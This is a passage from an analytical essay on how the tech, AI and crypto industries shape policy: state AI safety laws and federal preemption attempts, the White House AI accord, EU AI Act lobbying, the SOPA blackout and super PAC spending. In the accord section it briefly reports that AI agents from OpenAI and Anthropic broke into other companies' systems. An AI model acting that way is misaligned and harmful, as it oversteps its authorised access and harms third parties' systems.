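For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million in both states. Despite the companies' opposition, two states that had no rules on the safety of advanced models now have some. But the rules no longer allow a state to stop a release, which was probably the provision that would have cost developers the most. A researcher scoring preference attainment would give both sides partial credit, which seems about right.

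### Overriding the states

Once a state passes an AI law, the companies that opposed it need a court or a new law to remove it. Many therefore want preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that after Newsom signed SB 53, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued that Congress should now adopt a national framework.

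The first serious attempt came before SB 53, in May 2025, when the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill was exempt from the Senate's 60-vote rule, so the clause avoided the hardest step in the process. The Senate version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Opponents needed 51 votes to remove the clause from a bill that Republicans were determined to pass. They had to win all 47 Democrats and independents and four of the 53 Republicans.

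Opponents of the ban included most state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians who wanted protection from AI imitations. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, made a deal with Ted Cruz, who was leading the push for the ban, to make it shorter and add some exceptions. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, the newsletter's editor reacted by writing that AI safety advocates kept losing every major policy fight. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within 24 hours, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

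That margin exaggerates the defeat. Even Cruz voted to remove the clause once he had clearly lost, as senators often do. The vote would have been close if Blackburn had kept to her deal.

Republican leaders tried again in November, when they considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes lawmakers circulating the language in Congress. Trump publicly supported the idea the day after the press reported it, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a paper for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The leaders dropped the proposal in early December without a vote.

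In the third quarter of 2025, just before this attempt, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer. Nvidia had spent $80,000 in the same quarter of 2024. These totals can't be added up to get the cost of a failed campaign for preemption, because Nvidia's main concern was its sales to China and Anthropic had publicly opposed the ten-year ban.

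#### The executive orders

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Trump told federal officials to make state AI laws more costly for the states. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify the onerous laws. The task force began work in January 2026, but by late May important parts of the plan had stalled, according to *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates. The White House also pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah directly, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

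Colorado is the clearest case of a state retreating. In 2024 it passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators delayed the law, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department then sued to stop it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, criticised the replacement for dropping many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits can't have been the only cause, because Polis had doubts about the original law even as he signed it, and local businesses had lobbied against it for two years.

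In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency has no such power, and no court has decided the question.

#### A bill that both sides could block

Analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) said that by May 2026 technology companies were lobbying Congress harder for a national standard. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and in return the federal government would adopt its own safety rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described these rules as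 a national version of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models, which had been getting $15 million.

A trade like this gives both sides a reason to block. A House Democratic commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists industry, civil society and labour groups among its opponents. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal plan so far for the safety of advanced AI, but thinks its preemption made it worse than no law. Whether Bullock is right depends on what the states would do in three years. If they would pass little beyond what the draft contained, the public loses almost nothing, but if a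 state would have adopted outside audits or the power to stop a release, the public loses that protection and gets weaker federal rules.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preempting state law and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

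Democrats won the House in November. On 19 November Trahan proposed floor preemption, under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. Companies that want a single national rulebook would lose most of the benefit of a federal law, so they may prefer no law at all. The bill would also have to specify who decides whether a state law is more protective.

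#### The White House accord

Meanwhile, the administration was making agreements that needed no vote. In August 2026, the main AI companies agreed at the White House to let the government review their most advanced models before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the public could not read the terms. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish them.

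On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump described it as "morally binding". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to work to stop their systems from hacking others.

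The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely, and companies face no penalty for breaking it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as companies accepting responsibility. Such an agreement can reduce the pressure for a law, because officials can say they have already acted, but it can also provide the text for one. According to The Straits Times, Trump also said on the day of the signing he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not say who might sit on it.

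As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. California's and New York's safety laws are in force or about to be, Colorado has weakened its law on its own, and the federal government relies on promises.

### Does money mainly protect existing law?

The fights above can be sorted by whether most of the industry was defending existing law or trying to change it.

| Fight | Industry's position | Result for the industry | Who settled it |
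|---|---|---|---|
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act, 2022 | Defender | Won | Senate majority leader |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Defender | Won | Governor |
| SB 53, 2025 | Defender | New law without audits | Legislators and governor |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Defender | New law, much weakened | Governor |
| Ten-year ban on state laws, July 2025 | Challenger | Lost | Senate vote |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Challenger | Lost | Party leaders in Congress |
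| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Challenger | Got the order, but state laws stand | President |
| Colorado's AI law, 2026 | Challenger | Mostly won | Legislators and governor |
| White House accord, 2026 | Defender | No binding rules so far | President |

The industry got what it wanted or a much weaker rule in all five cases where it was the defender, but had only one real success in the four where it was the challenger. This matches Butler and Miller's result and the 98-issue study, in which much richer sides usually won when defending but not when challenging. But nine famous fights are the kind of sample that misleads, and the companies were seldom united. The accord is also hard to classify, since several signatories say they want a federal law.

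The ten-year ban is the most useful case for separating the effect of money from the advantage of defending existing law. The governors, attorneys general and campaign groups defending existing law had far less to spend than the companies, but they won through the same advantage that had helped Amazon and Google in 2022. This suggests that much of what looks like the power of money in the defensive cases is an advantage available to anyone who wants no change. Money may add to that advantage, but these cases can't show how much, because the defenders with money also had arguments that officials already found persuasive.

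Colorado doesn't fit the claim, because industry lobbying and a federal lawsuit helped undo a law that the state had already passed. However, the law had never taken effect, so companies weren't yet complying with it and few voters would have noticed its removal. Such a law is much easier to undo than one people have come to rely on, which gives opponents a reason to seek delays. SB 53 is a weaker exception, because the industry failed to stop it but had a large part in deciding its contents.

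In five of the nine cases one official settled the outcome, and only the ten-year ban was decided by a recorded vote on the industry's proposal. Large majorities of legislators voted for SB 1047 and for the first version of the RAISE Act, but the governor's preference prevailed both times. A company with access to the deciding official has less need to win over a legislature.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. The gift doesn't show that money produced the executive order or the accord. Trump had promised light regulation of AI before he took office, and companies that gave him much less signed the same accord. A gift of that size probably helps a donor get a meeting, which is about as much as the CREDO experiment found for ordinary donors.

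Relying on one official is also risky for the side that benefits. Newsom vetoed one safety bill and signed another a year later, and the industry lost its ten-year ban overnight when Blackburn changed her mind. The accord likewise depends on Trump, who can add to it or abandon it without asking Congress.

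## Public attention and technical rules

The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws failed in 2025 after governors, child safety groups and musicians made it a public fight. Most technology policy never gets that much attention, and the political scientist Pepper Culpepper thinks business does best on such issues. The main claim of *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper 2010), his book on corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much attention the public and the press pay to an issue.

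Takeover rules decide whether an outsider can buy a company against its managers' wishes, which can matter a great deal to its employees. Yet hardly any voters follow these rules, so a political party gains little by learning the subject or promoting a reform, as Culpepper (2012) explains in *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*. Legislators defer to people who already understand the subject, mostly managers, and often leave the details to expert committees on which managers sit. Journalists rely on the same people. Managers can influence the rules without threatening or paying off anyone, but they need staff who know the subject and attend every meeting, which a small campaign group usually can't afford. The help managers give officials resembles a legislative subsidy, except that many of these officials have no strong view of their own.

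When voters start to care about an issue, politicians can lose support by siding with managers. Knowing what the public will accept becomes more useful to them than technical advice.

Salience can also change because people create it, a main point of *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a set of articles on Culpepper's idea. Business also sometimes wins in public. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper recalls that Swiss business associations lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but beat a proposed inheritance tax by persuading voters that it would kill small family firms. Companies also have structural power, the influence they have because officials want their investment, jobs or technology. Hungary's government taxed foreign banks heavily but still looked after the German carmakers whose factories its economy depends on.

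### Two studies of European Union lobbying

Stevens and De Bruycker (2020), in *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*, tested whether money matters more when an issue gets little media coverage. They surveyed lobbyists on 41 EU policy issues in 2017 and 2018 and received 183 responses. They counted an organisation as influential only if it claimed influence and at least one other organisation on the issue agreed. They used staff numbers as a proxy for money.

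On issues that the media mostly ignored, an organisation with one staff member had an estimated 3 percent chance of being influential, and one with 50 had a 70 percent chance. On heavily covered issues, the smaller organisation's chance was 25 percent and the larger one's was 7 percent. In the contest over a proposed tax on financial transactions, for example, the European savings banks' association had more than 30 people in Brussels but no influence by this measure, while a debt-relief network with five people had a significant effect.

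The result for quiet issues fits Culpepper's theory, but the size of the effect is hard to trust because the study measures reputation. In the Swiss energy survey, groups with larger budgets had better reputations but not better results. Hiring more people is also unlikely to make a group less influential on a loud issue. The 7 percent probably reflects which rich groups are drawn into loud issues, which the study's controls for issue, position and type of group may have missed.

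Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, measured results instead. They took 70 laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed between 2008 and 2010, and interviewed the officials responsible. The officials identified 112 disputed issues and placed 1,043 lobbying positions on a scale from 0 to 100 for each issue. They also placed the outcome and what would have happened without a new law. A group's success is

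*s* = |*x* − *R*| − |*x* − *O*|

where *x* is what the group wanted, *R* the result if no law passed and *O* the actual outcome. One dispute concerned noise from car tyres. Manufacturers wanted no tighter limits (0), which was also what would have happened without a law. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100), and the outcome was about 75. The manufacturers therefore scored 0 − 75 = −75, and the environmental groups 100 − 25 = +75.

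| Issues | Average score, business | Average score, citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.8 | +25.2 |
| Little conflict between groups | +9.6 | +15.8 |
| Much conflict between groups | −8.7 | +28.1 |
| European Parliament shares the decision | −2.6 | +30.8 |
| European Parliament only consulted | +23.6 | +14.1 |

Counting any gain of more than five points as a win, 39 percent of business lobbyists and 65 percent of citizen groups won. Business did worse because the European Commission seldom proposes laws it expects to fail. Of its 125 proposals from 2008, 108 had passed by the time of the study and only eight had lapsed or been withdrawn. A company defending existing law in Washington can expect most bills to fail, but in Brussels it can usually only limit the damage once a proposal appears.

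The scoring makes business look weaker than another measure would. On the typical issue, business wanted a position of 27, citizen groups wanted 100, and the outcome was 50, much closer to what business wanted. About a third of business lobbyists wanted no change, so their best possible score was zero. The overall finding still holds when Dür and colleagues leave those groups out. The last row of the table also calls for caution, because the business averages are consistent with each other only if about 3 percent of the business scores came from issues on which the Parliament was merely consulted. In the full statistical model, the two kinds of group did equally well on those issues.

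In the same model, neither press coverage nor staff numbers predicted success. This seems to contradict Stevens and De Bruycker, but nearly all of these proposals had already appeared in at least two of five major newspapers, so the sample can't show what happens on issues that get little coverage.

Business averaged +7.7 on the 39 issues where no citizen group was active. Some of the conflict result is arithmetic, because groups that want nearly the same thing must get nearly the same score whatever the outcome. But that doesn't explain why business gained on quiet issues and lost on contested ones. Public attention may matter partly because it brings in opponents.

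Stevens, in *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, used interviews and 818 media articles on 56 EU issues and found that citizen groups had more influence than business on what the Commission took up or left alone, but only when the groups attracted media coverage. One of the two measures was again the groups' own opinion of their influence.

### The website blackout of 2012

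In the US, a little-known fight over online piracy became famous within weeks. Two bills, the House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Senate's PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), would have let the government act against foreign websites that distributed pirated films and music, partly by making search engines remove them from results. Hollywood, the record companies and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the bills, and members of both parties sponsored them. Internet companies opposed them.

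Which side had more money depends on the count.

| Measure | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Total lobbying on all subjects by organisations on each side | at least $64 million | at least $12.8 million |
| Contributions to senators, mid-2005 to mid-2011 | $14.4 million | $2.0 million |
| Lobbying by one leading member, first nine months of 2011 | $1.3 million (film studios' association) | $7.1 million (Google) |
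| Lobbyists hired by the industry | 241 | 246 |

The first row comes from ThinkProgress' *CHART* and the second from MapLight's *Online Piracy Legislation Gets Vote of Confidence from Sen. Harry Reid*. The other two come from the Sunlight Foundation's *How SOPA and PIPA did and didn't change how Washington lobbying works* (2012). Nobody knows how much either side spent on these bills alone. The supporters probably had more money, but their opponents were not poor.

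For over a year the argument over the bills stayed among specialists. *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) traced it through 9,757 online stories and the links between them, from September 2010 to January 2012. Small technology news sites, nonprofit groups and individuals were the most active early on. In November 2011 several nonprofits organised an "American Censorship Day", and the number of sources covering the bills in a week rose from about 40 to more than 160. On 22 December a user of the discussion site Reddit proposed a boycott of Go Daddy, a company that registers web addresses and supported SOPA. Go Daddy dropped its support the next day.

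On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia, Reddit and thousands of other sites went offline to protest SOPA and PIPA. More than 2,000 contributors had taken part in Wikipedia's decision. Google stayed online but put a link to a petition on its home page, and seven million people signed, according to Publishers Weekly's *After Protest, Legislators Withdraw Support for SOPA, PIPA*.

For *SOPA Opera Update*, ProPublica counted how many members of Congress supported and opposed the bills before and after the blackout. At the start of that Wednesday, 80 supported them and 31 opposed them. By early Thursday, 65 supported them, 101 opposed them, and another 41 leaned against them. At least six co-sponsors withdrew during the day, and no member announced new support. Two days after the blackout, Senate leaders postponed PIPA indefinitely, four days before its scheduled vote, and the House bill stalled too.

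Some of the new opponents may have already disliked the bills and only then found a reason to say so. But the co-sponsors had publicly supported them, and nothing else that Wednesday could plausibly have changed their minds. This is unusually clear evidence of what caused a change of position in Congress.

#### Did the internet companies buy the attention?

Fortune's *The secret behind the SOPA defeat* (2012) argued that people had mistaken a fight between two sets of business interests for a popular uprising. The Sunlight Foundation called the David and Goliath story mostly a myth. Mike Godwin, a former lawyer for Wikipedia's parent foundation, replied in a 2012 guest post for the Sunlight Foundation that Google's well-funded Washington office had achieved little against the bills until the public got involved.

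Benkler and colleagues' link data show that the campaign began outside the big companies and wasn't organised by professional lobbyists. But links between websites don't show who reached seven million people, and Google's home page surely accounted for much of that reach. Much of the country opened that page every day, and the companies' opponents couldn't match it by spending more on lobbyists. Using it cost the companies almost nothing, so a study of lobbying budgets would miss it.

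The opponents also only had to block a bill. Benkler and colleagues doubt that the episode would easily happen again, because the subject fascinated skilled internet users and Congress offers many places to stop a single proposal. A campaign to regulate internet companies could hardly expect those companies to promote it on their home pages.

### Comments on US agency rules

After Congress passes a law, a federal agency often has to write the detailed rules. It publishes a draft, invites comments and must consider them before issuing the final version. Anyone can comment, but few people know that a draft exists.

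*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with the changes agencies then made. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when business submitted a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found no advantage for business.

Draft rules can also change during review by the White House budget office, a stage that gets even less publicity. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules and found that lobbying was associated with changes during the review. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Both studies show only association, which could arise because a company has most reason to lobby when it thinks a rule can still change. Agencies may also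 listen to businesses because they need what businesses know about the cost of complying.

More recent work leaves it less clear how much comments achieve. A 2026 article by Alexander Love covered 854 rules and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time when they cited a comment. Love thinks agencies often mention comments, especially those from well-resourced groups, to protect the rule in court.

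#### Who brings evidence on AI?

A common worry about AI rules is that companies know so much more than regulators that they can overwhelm them with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examines the comments submitted on 40 federal proposals and requests for information on AI, from ten agencies. These drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed duplicates, mass mailings and comments under two pages, most of which came from individuals, and kept 2,664. They then used language models to extract every source the comments cited, and checked the results against comments they had labelled by hand.

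Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, and cited less than any other type of organisation. In comments of equal length, trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual companies, government bodies 2.2 times, and civil society groups and universities 2.3 to 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of companies. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as companies, which may be leaving the legal arguments to their associations.

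About 42 percent of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Commenters of every type also cited their own organisation's work. More than half of these self-citations came from 38 commenters, 5 percent of those examined for self-citation. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were companies.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators with information. The citations support that conclusion, but a company's most useful information is often something it doesn't have to cite, such as its own test results or what a requirement would cost, so a comment without citations can still be very influential. The study also didn't measure whether comments changed any rule, since many of the proposals hadn't yet led to one. Companies have other ways to reach officials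 as well.

Kevin Wei and three colleagues gave an early account of those other ways in a 2024 paper on regulatory capture, for which they interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy and ten named influence over academic research. These are informed impressions from a small group, and they reflect the experts' fears more than companies' actual success.

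### Europe's AI Act after its adoption

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 after three years of very public argument, but left much of the detail to later documents. The two most important were a code of practice on how developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, could meet their duties under the Act, and a set of technical standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

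Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, complained that the model developers, who would have to follow the code, got their own workshops with the drafters while most other participants had far less access. Meta and Google criticised the drafts in public, and the US government wrote to the Commission opposing them. Between drafts, large-scale discrimination moved from the list of risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess to a list they need only consider.

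The final code came out in July 2025, more than two months late. It still called for those developers to assess risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control, and in most cases to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Any industry effort to strip the code of its substance failed, though the industry did win concessions.

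The standards are the closest thing here to Culpepper's quiet politics. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law, so whoever writes them decides much of what the law requires in practice. A joint committee of two European standards bodies writes them, and most of its members volunteer on their employers' time. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten from civil society. These figures don't show what the company members changed. Companies also employ many of the engineers who can do the work.

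The standards were supposed to be ready in 2025 but weren't. That July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause within days, but in November it proposed one for the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay these rules until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

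The lobbying was heavy. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl put the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year in 2025, a third more than in 2023, though that figure covers every digital subject. But there were other reasons for delay, some of them good. Without standards, companies would have had no agreed way of showing that they complied with the rules. Many governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce them. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause, and so had Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, whose report on Europe's weak growth had shaped the Commission's programme. President Trump was threatening tariffs over digital rules that affected American companies.

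The missing standards were probably the strongest of these reasons, and the hardest for the Act's defenders to answer. They were not entirely separate from industry influence, because company employees made up much of the committee that was late in writing them, but there is no good evidence that anyone slowed the work on purpose. The Act's delay also fits Dür and colleagues' finding that Commission proposals usually pass, and this time companies wanted the proposal.

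In January 2026 there was an outcry over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had been producing sexualised images of real women and children at users' request. Negotiators then added to the May deal a ban on AI systems that make such images without consent. The deal therefore tightened the rule that the public had noticed and postponed the ones it hadn't, much as Culpepper would predict. But the ban cost most AI companies very little, so it is weak evidence of what public anger could do against an industry determined to resist.

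## Election spending by crypto and AI groups

The lobbying in the EU and in US agencies was aimed at people who already held office, whereas election spending can also affect who gets elected. Advertising may persuade voters, and if it persuades enough of them, a different person takes the seat and may vote differently on policy. The spending may also frighten people already in office, including many the group never spends money on. A super PAC can fail at one of these and succeed at another.

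Companies and investors in cryptocurrency ("crypto") and AI have run the largest recent trial of all three. They spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

### Persuading voters

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who ran the CREDO experiment on donors' meetings, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). In a typical experiment, a campaign contacted randomly chosen voters by post, by phone or at the door, and researchers compared their choices with those of voters it did not contact. In general elections, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was about zero.

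The researchers found two exceptions. Contacting voters months before an election had an effect when measured immediately, but the effect faded before election day. Contact also worked when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had put great effort into identifying voters who would object to it.

Party labels probably explain the zero effect in general elections. By the autumn most voters know which party they prefer, and they learn little from one more leaflet. Party labels don't help voters choose in a primary, where every candidate belongs to the same party and many voters know almost nothing about any of them. Ballot measures have no party labels either. Kalla and Broockman did find that contact persuaded people in primaries and on ballot measures, though from a smaller set of experiments.

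Super PACs mostly buy television and online advertising, which few of those experiments tested. The evidence on advertising suggests that its effects are small and fade quickly. In 59 experiments, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 34,000 people advertisements from the 2016 presidential race. A single advertisement moved vote choice by less than one percentage point on average. In early 2006 the Texas governor's campaign let political scientists randomize when its television advertising started in each part of the state. Heavy advertising raised support for the governor by about five points in the week it aired, but the gain was gone a week or two later. John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied election results from 2000 to 2018 and found that television advertising mattered more in races for Congress and state office than for president, which fits the idea that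 advertising has the most effect when voters know little about the candidates.

Small effects can decide close races. Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams compared states where *Citizens United* ended bans on corporate independent expenditure with states that had no such bans. They estimated that the ruling raised Republican candidates' chances of winning state house seats by about four percentage points. That is a large effect for advertising that barely moves the average voter, but a one-point shift in the vote changes the margin by two points, and many legislative races finish that close. The estimate assumes that, without the ruling, the Republican surge of 2010 would have been equally strong in both groups of states, which is hard to check.

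### From a seat to a vote

Winning a seat affects policy only if the two candidates would act differently. The number of votes a group can expect to gain in the legislature is

*v* = Δ*p* × (*a* − *b*)

where Δ*p* is the change in the favoured candidate's chance of winning, *a* is that candidate's chance of voting the group's way once in office, and *b* is the opponent's. Suppose $10 million raises a House candidate's chance by 10 percentage points, which would be a very good result, and that the candidate would support the group's bill with a probability of 90 percent and the opponent with 40. Then *v* is 0.1 × 0.5, or a twentieth of one vote out of 435. At that price an expected vote costs $200 million.

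Buying votes in this way is a poor use of money unless the bill is very close. Frightening sitting members could be far cheaper, because all of them can see when a colleague is defeated. If spending $10 million against one member leads five others to change their votes, each vote has cost $2 million, and the group gains those votes even if its target wins after a difficult campaign.

It is much harder to measure whether such deterrence happens. Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines used the same natural experiment in a 2021 article and found that states adopted more policies favouring corporations after *Citizens United* removed their bans. Policies with no bearing on corporations did not shift. This is some of the best evidence that independent expenditure changes policy, but it can't show whether the money worked by replacing legislators or by frightening them.

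### Fairshake in 2024

The crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz fund Fairshake, a super PAC. Fairshake and its two affiliates, one for each party, spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections, and the candidates they backed won 53 of 58 races. Few of their advertisements mentioned crypto. Their four biggest races were for Senate seats.

| Race in 2024 | Spending | Result | Other explanations |
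|---|---|---|---|
| California primary | $10 million against Katie Porter | Porter came third | Adam Schiff already led, and his own advertising helped a Republican into second place |
| Ohio | $40 million for Bernie Moreno against Sherrod Brown | Moreno won by under 4 points | Trump carried the state by 11 points |
| Michigan | $10 million for Elissa Slotkin | Slotkin won by 0.3 points | Any of many things could have decided so close a race |
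| Arizona | $10 million for Ruben Gallego | Gallego won by 2.4 points | His opponent had lost a statewide race two years before |

Fairshake also spent against Representatives Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush, who both lost their primaries, but a pro-Israel super PAC spent several times as much in each race.

The Ohio result established Fairshake's reputation. Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was the most powerful critic of crypto in Congress. Afterwards Fairshake said he would be leaving "thanks to our efforts" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*), and Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, called being anti-crypto "a good way to end your career". Brown had run well ahead of his party's presidential candidate. Moreno might easily have won without the $40 million, but the race finished within four points, so nobody can be sure.

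#### The laws that followed

In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar. The Senate had passed it 68 to 30 and the House 308 to 122. The House also passed the CLARITY Act, which would give much of the oversight of crypto trading to a regulator the industry prefers, but the Senate did not pass it that year. A few months before the GENIUS Act became law, Congress repealed a tax-reporting rule for some crypto trading services.

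Fairshake's money did not produce these results by changing who held office. Eighteen Democrats voted for the GENIUS Act in the Senate, and the bill had eight more votes than the 60 it needed to end debate. Of the general-election contests in the table, only Ohio's plausibly turned a no vote into a yes, since the Republicans who lost in Michigan and Arizona would probably have voted for the bill too. Democrats would have lost control of the Banking Committee even if Brown had won, because Republicans would still have held 52 Senate seats instead of 53.

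The spending more likely influenced policy through deterrence. Senate Democrats blocked the GENIUS Act in a procedural vote in May 2025, partly because Trump's family had its own stablecoin business. Within two weeks, after some changes to the text, enough of them voted to let it proceed. Any Democrat who feared the kind of spending that crypto groups had directed against Sherrod Brown in 2024 had a reason to accept the changes.

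The strongest of three rival explanations is the change of president. In May 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate, both chambers voted to cancel accounting guidance that discouraged banks from holding crypto for customers. The Senate vote was 60 to 38. President Biden vetoed the measure, and Trump's appointees withdrew the guidance in their first week. So at least one of the industry's requests had majority support in Congress before Fairshake defeated Brown, and the obstacle was Biden's veto. Trump had promised during the campaign to make the United States the world's crypto capital, and his Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase without any vote in Congress.

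The opposition was also weak. Banks were the only rich interest group with much to lose, and they got a clause that forbids stablecoin issuers from paying interest. Progress was slower where the two industries still disagreed. In January 2026 the Senate Banking Committee postponed work on its own version of the CLARITY Act while banks and crypto firms were fighting over the rewards that exchanges pay to stablecoin holders.

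The third is low salience. Hardly anyone chose a senator for their views on stablecoins, so a Democrat who voted yes risked little at home. Culpepper would expect business to win under those conditions.

Two House votes give a rough idea of how much Fairshake's 2024 success added to its influence. In May 2024 the House passed an earlier version of the CLARITY Act with 71 Democrats in favour. In July 2025, after Brown's defeat, 78 Democrats voted for the new version. If that defeat had badly frightened the party, the number would probably have risen by more. But Fairshake had already raised a large sum and campaigned against Porter before the first vote, so the 71 may include members who were already worried about it. The bills also differed, and the Trump family's crypto interests gave some Democrats a new reason to vote no. At most, the votes suggest that Fairshake's 2024 success somewhat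 widened an already comfortable margin.

### Two AI networks

AI companies' investors and executives copied crypto's approach. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter limits on election money, found that a few AI companies and individuals had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. Unlike crypto donors, AI donors split into two camps.

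Leading the Future launched in August 2025. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million, separate from their gift to MAGA Inc. The Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale also donated. The network spends through Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It says it supports regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*.

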